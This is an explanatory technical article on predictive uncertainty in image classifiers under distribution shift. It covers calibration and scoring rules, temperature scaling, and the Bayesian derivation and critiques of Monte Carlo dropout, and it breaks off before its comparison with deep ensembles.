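# How Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles compare in uncertainty under distribution shift

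## What is predictive uncertainty, and how is it scored when the data change?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their many internal numbers, called weights, from labelled examples. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt about a single classification, expressed as a number that another part of a system can act on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network gives no confident answer, and a hospital should pass a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

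Both uses depend on the number staying informative when inputs stop resembling the training data, which is when errors are most likely. Two popular methods for estimating uncertainty are Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) and deep ensembles. MC dropout runs one network several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. Each run is called a stochastic pass. A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, called members, which are trained from different random initial weights, and it uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train, so it matters whether MC dropout can also show when inputs are beyond what the model can handle reliably. The usual baseline for both is a single trained network, run once with dropout off at prediction time.

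### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities always add up to one over the classes in the training set, so none can be assigned to "none of these". The softmax formula also includes no test of whether the input resembles the training data.

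Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common family, approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. ReLU units pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network made of them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input moving outward along a ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate, and unless the leading rates tie, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit. For example, if logits of 2, 1 and 0 grow tenfold to 20, 10 and 0, confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.99995.

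The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise until their normally trained networks gave 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Across four image datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%.

Some classifiers avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, approach equal probabilities for every class as that distance grows. For ordinary networks, the later paper *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that arbitrarily high confidence can then no longer occur far from the training data. This guarantee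 applies to very distant points and is much weaker for inputs such as a sharp photograph of an animal missing from the training set.

### Two sources of doubt, two kinds of shift

A probability of 0.5 can arise for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Aleatoric uncertainty, as in the coin toss, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, as in the translation, comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce.

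The line between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes can overlap too much to tell apart on one measurement, yet separate cleanly once a second is available. Nor does more data always remove epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that it can remain however much training data is collected, if the missing fact affects labels only in a region the training data never reach.

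Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, and it creates such regions. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of shift.

A corrupted input is an image altered by noise, blur or similar damage, whose correct label is still one of the classes in the training set. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of damage at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy falls as the damage increases, and ideally confidence should fall with it.

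An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the training classes. The standard test shows a network trained on CIFAR-10 the images of SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Every answer the network can give is wrong, so there is no accuracy for its confidence to match, and all a test can check is whether uncertainty is higher than on familiar images. (Some papers call any shifted input OOD. The narrower sense keeps apart two cases that need different scores.)

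### Scoring probabilities against labels

Where correct labels exist, the natural demand is calibration, or agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions nⱼ in its bin:

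ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |accⱼ − confⱼ|

A lower expected calibration error is better. A bin that holds half the predictions, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, adds 0.1 to the total. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, as did *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), which compares ensembles with substitutes that need fewer computing resources.

A useless model can get a perfect ECE. For example, with ten equally common classes, a model could assign each class a probability of 0.1 for every input. Whichever class it picks, it is right 10% of the time at 10% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia and colleagues make the general point that any model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

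Proper scoring rules close this loophole. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give the condition: on average over the true outcomes, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities, and only the true probabilities score as well. Two such rules recur throughout this literature. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

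Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who gives 0.7 can expect a score of 0.42, while one who exaggerates to 0.9 can expect 0.50. The input-blind model with ten classes scores 0.90, even though its ECE is perfect.

Some papers divide the sum by the number of classes. Ovadia and colleagues give that version of the formula, but they report a median of 0.425 for the single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With ten classes, the division would cap the score at 0.2, so the values in their tables are evidently undivided sums.

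Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the other proper rule:

NLL = −ln p(correct class)

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. In a two-class problem, a forecast of 0.99 for the wrong class scores 1.96 on Brier and 4.6 on NLL. Raising the forecast to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier score but doubles the NLL to 9.2. A few very confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average NLL, which Ovadia and colleagues list as its drawback.

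The Brier score equals the spread of the labels, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit, called resolution, for forecasts that depart informatively from the overall class frequencies. Both the penalty and the resolution are zero for the input-blind model. ECE measures only something like the penalty, leaving out the other two terms.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling reduces miscalibration with little computation and without changing the trained network. It divides all the logits by a single temperature T before the softmax. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples held out from training, then uses it for every later prediction. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted classes and accuracy stay the same.

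Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The original error came mostly from overconfidence, which they attributed to the fact that training can still lower the loss by inflating a large network's probabilities once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, think the full explanation is more complicated, because in theoretical work on simpler models, calibration does not simply worsen as models grow. They still describe temperature scaling as the most popular method for correcting calibration, and they prove that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's probabilities more spread out.

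Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling assumes the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the test data. A temperature fitted on clean photographs therefore carries no information about blurred ones. Temperature scaling also cannot fix the high confidence far from the training data that Hein and colleagues proved, because logits that grow without limit still do so after being divided by a fixed number.

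### Scoring uncertainty without labels

For an OOD input there is no correct class to compare with, and the scores have to come from the predictions alone. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the average prediction p̄ is over the classes:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

Entropy measures total uncertainty, whatever its source. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, where the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

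MC dropout and deep ensembles produce several predictions for each input, and this allows a finer measure. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the M separate predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

This quantity is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. Zamyatin and colleagues compute it too but call it Jensen-Shannon divergence, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to stochastic passes.

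A small example shows what it adds. Suppose a two-class network makes four stochastic passes over each of two inputs. The passes give these probabilities for the first class:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the passes | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.64 |

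A and B have the same average prediction, and therefore the same entropy. On A, every pass gives even odds, as it should for a fair coin toss. On B, each pass gives one class a probability near 1, but half the passes favor one class and half favor the other. Researchers usually interpret A's uncertainty as aleatoric and B's as mostly epistemic. A single network that makes one prediction per input can't support this distinction, because there are no other predictions to compare it with.

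Disagreement is best treated as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because it can be low even when the input is unfamiliar. If all four passes gave 0.99 on a picture of something outside both classes, entropy would be 0.06 and disagreement 0, both too low to flag the picture. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off.

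Any of these quantities can be used to detect OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the simplest one, treating low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Such detectors are commonly scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and random guessing gives 0.5. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.3 and two OOD inputs score 0.2 and 0.6, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

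### Why calibration and ranking come apart

AUROC depends only on how a model's confidences rank inputs, so a model can score well on it even when the confidences themselves are badly wrong. Hein and colleagues trained a network on the SVHN house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its average confidence on the photographs was 0.73, which was unjustified because they contain none of the ten digits it was trained to recognize. Its average confidence on real digits was 0.98, and the AUROC was 0.938 because digits nearly always received higher confidence than photographs. This ranking is good but not reliable enough to trust blindly, since a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits would also have accepted 35% of the photographs.

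A model can also be well calibrated but rank inputs no better than chance. The input-blind model has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every input the same score. With two classes, changing the temperature alters every confidence, which can improve or worsen calibration, but it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

What an uncertainty estimate must get right depends on its use. To send the most doubtful tenth of cases to a human, it only has to rank the cases correctly. The probabilities must also be accurate if someone uses them to weigh the harm of a missed tumour against the harm of a biopsy.

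A method can improve calibration under corruption without clearly improving the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Zamyatin and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and compared MC dropout, using four stochastic passes, with a single network. On the most heavily corrupted images, MC dropout cut ECE from 0.323 to 0.251. On SVHN, its AUROC was 0.884 and the single network's was 0.893, a difference well within the margin of error.

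## How does Monte Carlo dropout produce an uncertainty estimate?

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, where a network does much better on its training examples than on new ones. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues switched off each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability 0.5 every time the network processed a training example. No unit can rely on the others being present, so each has to learn a feature that is useful with many combinations of other units. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best plain network had made 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout and a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130.

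*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes training as sampling from 2ᴺ "thinned" networks, where N is the number of units that can each be on or off. These networks all share one set of weights. At prediction time, ordinary dropout keeps every unit on and halves the outgoing weights because twice as many units are active. Hinton and colleagues found that a single pass through this "mean network" performs about as well as averaging many thinned networks. MC dropout measures how much the thinned networks differ, which the single pass doesn't show.

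### The procedure

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. For a classifier, the steps are:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run the same input through it T times, with a new random choice of dropped units each time.
3. Average the T sets of softmax probabilities to get the prediction.
4. Compute the uncertainty from the same T sets, for example as predictive entropy or disagreement.

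In regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, the prediction is again the average of the T outputs ŷₜ, and the uncertainty is a variance:

ȳ = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ȳ²

The last two terms together are the sample variance of the passes. The first term, 1/τ, is the variance of the model's assumed measurement noise, where τ is the precision of that noise.

Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, which add 4 and 2 to the output when they are on, and each stays on with probability 0.5. The four equally likely outputs are 0, 2, 4 and 6, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 5. The mean network also outputs 3, but with no variance. If τ is 2, the assumed noise adds 0.5, for a total variance of 5.5. This noise is the same for every input, so only the sample variance can show that one input is less familiar than another.

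Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth graphs, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel, although the total computation grows with the number of passes.

### The Bayesian idea behind it

Any network with random noise in it will produce some spread, so the spread needs a justification before anyone treats it as uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani argue that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights ω. The training inputs X and outputs Y turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The prediction for a new input x* averages over all possible weights:

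p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

When many different weights are plausible given the data and they produce different outputs, the prediction is spread out. This spread represents epistemic uncertainty.

The exact posterior of a neural network is out of reach computationally. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions match. Nobody can calculate the divergence from an unknown posterior directly, but minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing

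−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the training data. The second term grows as q moves away from the prior p(ω).

Gal and Ghahramani approximate a deep Gaussian process in this way. An ordinary Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a covariance function, which specifies how closely the function's values at any two inputs are related. Given data, the process returns a mean and an error bar at every input. With the squared exponential, a common covariance function, the error bars widen away from the data. Exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, which is impractical for large datasets.

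A Gaussian process can be connected to a neural network by defining its covariance function as an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then approximating that average with a finite number of units. The result has the form of an ordinary network layer with random weights. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one process into the next, as a deep network does with its layers.

### From the posterior to the dropout loss

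The approximate posterior has a very simple form. For layer i, the random weight matrix is

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), with each zᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is a fixed matrix of learned weights, and each zᵢⱼ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. Because pᵢ is the probability of keeping a unit, a dropout rate of 0.1 means pᵢ = 0.9. When zᵢⱼ is 0, it zeroes out column j of the matrix, which holds all the weights leading out of unit j in the layer below. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as choosing which units to drop, and training adjusts only the matrices Mᵢ.

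The first term of the objective sums one integral over q for each of the N training examples. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each integral from a single random draw ω̂ₙ, and this estimate is correct on average. Dropout training already makes one such draw per example when it picks a new random set of units to drop.

The KL term would be infinite if computed exactly, because each column of W is either exactly zero or exactly its learned value, while the prior is smooth. In the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) therefore replace the exact values with extremely narrow bell curves. The narrowness contributes a large constant that does not depend on M, so they drop it. For a layer with many hidden units, the remaining KL term is approximately (pᵢl²/2)‖Mᵢ‖², plus a similar term for the biases (constants added to each unit's input). Here ‖Mᵢ‖² is the sum of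 the squared weights, and l is the prior's length-scale, which expresses how slowly the function should vary with its input.

Dividing everything by τN gives

(1/N) Σₙ [−log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ) / τ] + Σᵢ (pᵢl² / 2τN) ‖Mᵢ‖² + bias terms

In regression with Gaussian noise, the bracket equals half the squared error plus a constant. The usual loss for a network with dropout is

(1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖² + bias terms

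where E is the prediction error and λ is the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The two expressions have the same form, and setting their weight penalties equal gives the identity

τ = pl² / (2Nλ)

For example, with 1,000 training examples, p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the precision is 4.5 and the assumed noise variance is 0.22. If the noise and length-scale stay fixed, doubling the data halves the weight decay, so the prior has less influence. For classification, τ is 1 and E is the negative log-likelihood.

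On this account, training a network with dropout and weight decay fits an approximate posterior, q, and each stochastic pass is a prediction from one draw of q. According to the derivation, q is the best available approximation among distributions of its form, but it may still be far from the true posterior. Gal and Ghahramani warn that variational methods underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the chosen family, and later critics have disputed the Bayesian interpretation altogether.

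The derivation also requires dropout before every layer of weights. Image networks of the time usually had it only near the output. Gal and Ghahramani interpret such networks as a mix of Bayesian layers and ordinary layers with fixed weights.

### Extrapolating carbon dioxide levels

Gal and Ghahramani first tested the spread on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the series, then used them to predict values well beyond it. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At one distant point, the network with ordinary dropout predicted a value of 0, which was clearly wrong, and gave no indication of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the mean prediction was still wrong but had a wide uncertainty band.

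The uncertainty band widened with distance only for ReLU networks. For networks with TanH units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1, the band stayed bounded, and the graph shows it at eight standard deviations instead of two. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the difference to the covariance functions that the two kinds of unit approximate.

If the units in the last hidden layer contribute amounts aₖ to the output, dropping each one independently with probability p produces a variance of p(1 − p) Σₖ aₖ². As the input moves away from the data, this variance can grow without limit with ReLU units but stays bounded with TanH units. Dropout alone therefore does not guarantee a wider uncertainty band far from the data, because the width also depends on the choice of unit.

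A companion test used a record of solar irradiance (the sun's energy reaching a given area) with stretches removed from the middle. A ReLU network's uncertainty rose inside the gaps, but Gal and Ghahramani judged the network overconfident there. They also state that MC dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated and that its scale can vary between datasets. For example, a standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all other inputs get between 0.2 and 2, but low if most get between 10 and 15. For regression, they propose comparing each new input's standard deviation with those for known data, which uses the standard deviation to rank inputs by uncertainty.

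### A rotated digit and a learning agent

For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 only before the last layer. They made 100 stochastic passes over each of 12 progressively rotated images of the digit 1. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images it classified as 5, the logits of different classes overlapped across passes, and the softmax outputs varied widely. An operator could reasonably have asked a human to label those two images.

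On the right-most images, however, the spread for class 7 was low. The spread was largest while the predicted digit was changing and shrank once the passes consistently predicted the wrong digit. The experiment is an illustration with one rotated image and has no error rate or AUROC to show how often the spread can be used to detect such mistakes.

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become highly confident far from the data, and averaging passes does not remove this confidence either. Dropping units from a ReLU network leaves another ReLU network, so their theorem applies to each pass. Far enough from the data, the average can remain uncertain only if different passes favor different classes.

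Gal and Ghahramani also used the spread in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, where it was rewarded for reaching red circles and penalized for reaching green ones. Before each move, it made one stochastic pass and chose the action with the highest predicted value. It therefore sometimes chose actions whose values were uncertain, which encouraged exploration. After an initial random phase, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for a standard agent that explored by making occasional random moves. The dropout agent's progress appeared to stop after about 1,000 batches, because it was still exploring when the standard agent had largely stopped.

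### Ten regression datasets

In their main quantitative test, Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, with tasks such as predicting house prices and the strength of concrete. The first method was an earlier form of variational inference (VI) by Graves (2011). The second was probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) by Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), which propagates probability distributions through the network during training.

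The networks had one small hidden layer, with dropout rates of only 0.05 or 0.005. The researchers chose τ by its performance on held-out data, set the length-scale to 0.01 for most datasets and calculated the weight decay from the identity above. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of an error, and the NLL, which also accounts for the predicted uncertainty. Lower is better for both, and the ± values are standard errors.

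| Dataset (examples) | Score | VI | PBP | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing (506) | RMSE | 4.32 ± 0.29 | 3.01 ± 0.18 | 2.97 ± 0.19 |
| | NLL | 2.90 ± 0.07 | 2.57 ± 0.09 | 2.46 ± 0.06 |
| Protein Structure (45,730) | RMSE | 4.84 ± 0.03 | 4.73 ± 0.01 | 4.36 ± 0.01 |
| | NLL | 2.99 ± 0.01 | 2.97 ± 0.00 | 2.89 ± 0.00 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics (308) | RMSE | 6.89 ± 0.67 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.11 ± 0.09 |
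| | NLL | 3.43 ± 0.16 | 1.63 ± 0.02 | 1.55 ± 0.03 |

MC dropout had the best NLL on all ten datasets. Its advantage in RMSE was less consistent. PBP had the lowest RMSE on the yacht data, two datasets were tied at the reported precision, and the difference on Boston Housing was much smaller than the standard errors. A later update trained MC dropout for ten times as long, which reduced its RMSE on the yacht data from 1.11 to 0.72, but did not give PBP the same extra training.

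On Boston Housing, most of Monte Carlo dropout's advantage over VI did not depend on any spread between passes. In a further run with the dropout rate set to zero, all passes were identical and the only uncertainty left was the constant noise term. That network still scored an NLL of 2.59, close to PBP's 2.57 and far better than VI's 2.90. Dropout improved the NLL to 2.46.

These results provide little evidence about distribution shift, because the test examples were random samples from the same datasets as the training examples. The comparison also did not include an ensemble. Averaging separately trained networks was already an established way to improve accuracy, and Hinton and colleagues had noted that the winner of a 2010 image-recognition contest averaged six models. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues published their deep-ensemble method later in 2016.

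### No second training run

MC dropout was appealing in large part because dropout was already in common use, and Gal and Ghahramani could get an uncertainty estimate from an existing dropout network without changing its weights or retraining it. The variational methods they considered needed twice as many parameters for a network of the same size and took longer to train. In *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) also write that the advantage of MC dropout over Bayesian networks and ensembles is that it leaves the training procedure unchanged.

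This advantage depends on the network already having dropout. Labach and colleagues report that some researchers found little or no benefit from dropout in image networks that use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. If the developers omitted dropout for that reason, they would have to add it and retrain the network before following the standard procedure.

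## Does the spread between dropout passes measure lack of knowledge?

A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be small where a model has plenty of relevant data and large where it has little. For the simplest possible network, the variance between dropout passes has an exact formula that does not include the amount of data.

### One linear unit

Take a single unit that multiplies each input xₖ by a weight wₖ and adds up the results. Dropout keeps each input with probability q and otherwise sets it to zero. Most software also divides the surviving inputs by q, which leaves the average output unchanged:

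f = (1/q) Σₖ dₖ wₖ xₖ

Here dₖ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q). The choices are independent and their variances add up:

Var(f) = ((1 − q)/q) Σₖ wₖ² xₖ²

With weights of (1, 1) and q = 0.9, the factor in front is 1/9, so the variance is 0.22 for the input (1, 1) and 0.89 for the input (2, 2). The second variance is four times the first only because the input values are twice as large. For fixed weights, the spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the signal, so it would be the same even if the training set held a million examples like (2, 2) and none like (1, 1).

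Exact Bayesian inference gives very different answers for the same unit. Suppose that each weight has a normal prior with variance 1, that the noise variance is also 1, and that every training example has the input (2, 2). *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives the exact posterior for linear models of this kind, from which the variance at any input follows:

| Input | Dropout variance, any amount of data | Exact variance, 1 example | Exact variance, 100 examples |
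|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| (2, 2) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| (1, −1) | 0.22 | 2 | 2 |

The match after one example is a coincidence. Examples at (2, 2) constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference, which determines the output at (1, −1). The exact variance there stays at 2 regardless of the number of examples. Dropout gives (1, −1) the same variance as (1, 1), because squaring the inputs removes the sign.

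Ian Osband raised the objection that dropout's spread does not depend on the data in a 2016 workshop note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. One possible answer is that training changes the weights, and the amount of data might matter that way. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extended Osband's analysis, corrected its formula for the trained weights, and found that in a linear network it does not. Their network has K weights and no varying input, so all it can learn is the average ȳ of its targets. With a dropout rate of r = 1 − q and no rescaling, the variance after training is

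Var(f) = K r(1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)²

This network's standard deviation depends on the average target, which is odd for a measure of ignorance, and not on the number of examples or their scatter. Converting temperatures of about 10 °C to kelvin, where they become about 283, would make the standard deviation 28 times larger, although the data would carry the same information.

Verdoja and Kyrki trained such a network, with 500 weights, on 3,200 targets averaging 10. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the measured variance from 0.058 to 0.214. Giving the targets ten times the standard deviation, with the rate at 0.2, increased the measured variance only to 0.076. The usual variance of an estimated average, σ²/n, would have risen a hundredfold, from 0.0003 to 0.03. Verdoja and Kyrki did not vary the number of examples, so their claim about the amount of data rests on the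 formula.

In small non-linear networks trained on 32,000 examples, the spread again grew with the dropout rate and with the value of the output. But when the target was a noisy constant and the last layer had a bias, training set all the weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, so the spread vanished.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the objection for any architecture. Copying every training example a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the same weights remain optimal and the dropout passes have the same spread. An agent that relies on dropout therefore cannot distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones.

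Osband and colleagues call this result "somewhat contrived", and it does assume fixed weight decay, whereas the variational derivation implies that weight decay should fall as the dataset grows. But the formula in *Deep Insights* for a linear unit's best weights at a fixed dropout rate already includes this decrease, and both the weights and the variance still settle at non-zero values as data accumulate.

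### Fitting the dropout rate

The standard reply is that the dropout rate must be fitted to the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed rate causes what they call a degeneracy. At a fixed rate, a network can reduce the spread between its passes only by shrinking its weights, and it can't shrink them far and still fit the data. Their method, concrete dropout, learns a separate rate for each layer during training.

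The KL term in the variational objective has a part that depends on the rate alone. It makes no difference when the rate is fixed, but it matters once training can change the rate:

−(K/N) H(r), where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

K is the number of inputs to the layer and N is the number of training examples. H(r) is highest at r = 0.5, so this term pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5. Prediction error pulls it towards zero, because dropout noise makes the fit worse. As N grows, the H(r) term weakens and the rate should fall.

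Gradient-based training can't adjust the probability of an on/off choice directly. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the choice with a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid((1/t) · [ln r − ln(1 − r) + ln u − ln(1 − u)])

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, u is a random number from the same range, and t is set to 0.1. A z near 1 drops the unit and a z near 0 keeps it. If the dropout rate r is 0.2, for example, u = 0.9 gives z = 0.9997 and u = 0.7 gives z = 0.005. Nearly all values of u put z close to 0 or 1, but z still has a gradient with respect to r.

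Gal and colleagues tested the method on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread fell too. The spread should fall as data is added, but it falls slowly. In a graph of a near-identical experiment in *Deep Insights*, the standard deviation between passes is still above 0.5 with 10,000 examples. A straight line fitted to the same points by least squares would have a standard error of about 0.01 in the middle of the data. A network with millions of weights can represent far more than straight lines, so some extra uncertainty is justified, though it is hard to say how much.

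As the training set of MNIST digits grew, the learned dropout rates fell to zero in the first two layers but changed little in the later ones. In a large model that labels every pixel of a street scene, concrete dropout scored 67.4 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct labels, compared with 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate, and was better calibrated. These tests did not measure uncertainty on shifted inputs.

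The reply also has theoretical support. *Deep Insights* proves that in Bayesian linear regression the optimal dropout rate approaches zero as the data grow without limit, so the spread disappears, as it should. Osband and colleagues point out that concrete dropout doesn't guarantee how quickly this happens or how close the result is to exact inference.

The objective used to fit the dropout rate can also favor a bad rate. In an experiment with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, Gal and Mark van der Wilk compared the variational objective with the log-likelihood of test data at several dropout rates. When the assumed noise precision τ was 20 or 50, the two scores improved together. When τ was 10, the objective favored a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although the test log-likelihood was worse at 0.5. One possible explanation in *Deep Insights* is that the rate is part of the model rather than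 the approximation, in which case scores at different rates are not comparable.

Fitting the rate also leaves half of the original objection unanswered. In the example with 100 training inputs at (2, 2), a keep probability of 0.9988 would match the exact variance of 0.0025 at (1, 1). The variance at (1, −1) would then also be 0.0025, about 800 times too low. Giving each coordinate its own rate would not help, because the two points have the same squared coordinates. In a linear unit, a fitted rate can correct the overall size of the spread, but it cannot make the spread larger in the direction where data are missing, which is what matters under distribution shift.

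### A posterior made of separate points

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, question the approximate posterior as a whole. Dropout passes can only sample from a finite set of weight settings. For a unit with weights (1, 1), the set is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If dropout switches P weights on or off independently, there are 2ᴾ settings, and any other setting has probability zero.

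Le Folgoc and colleagues tested MC dropout on a curve built from ten fixed bump-shaped functions, each multiplied by a random weight. MC dropout could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 curves. The true curve was not among them, so MC dropout gave it zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout approximation was infinite, while for Gaussian approximations it was between 0.8 and 4.2.

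Any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble, would also get an infinite score, but its predictions could still be good if some members came close to the true function.

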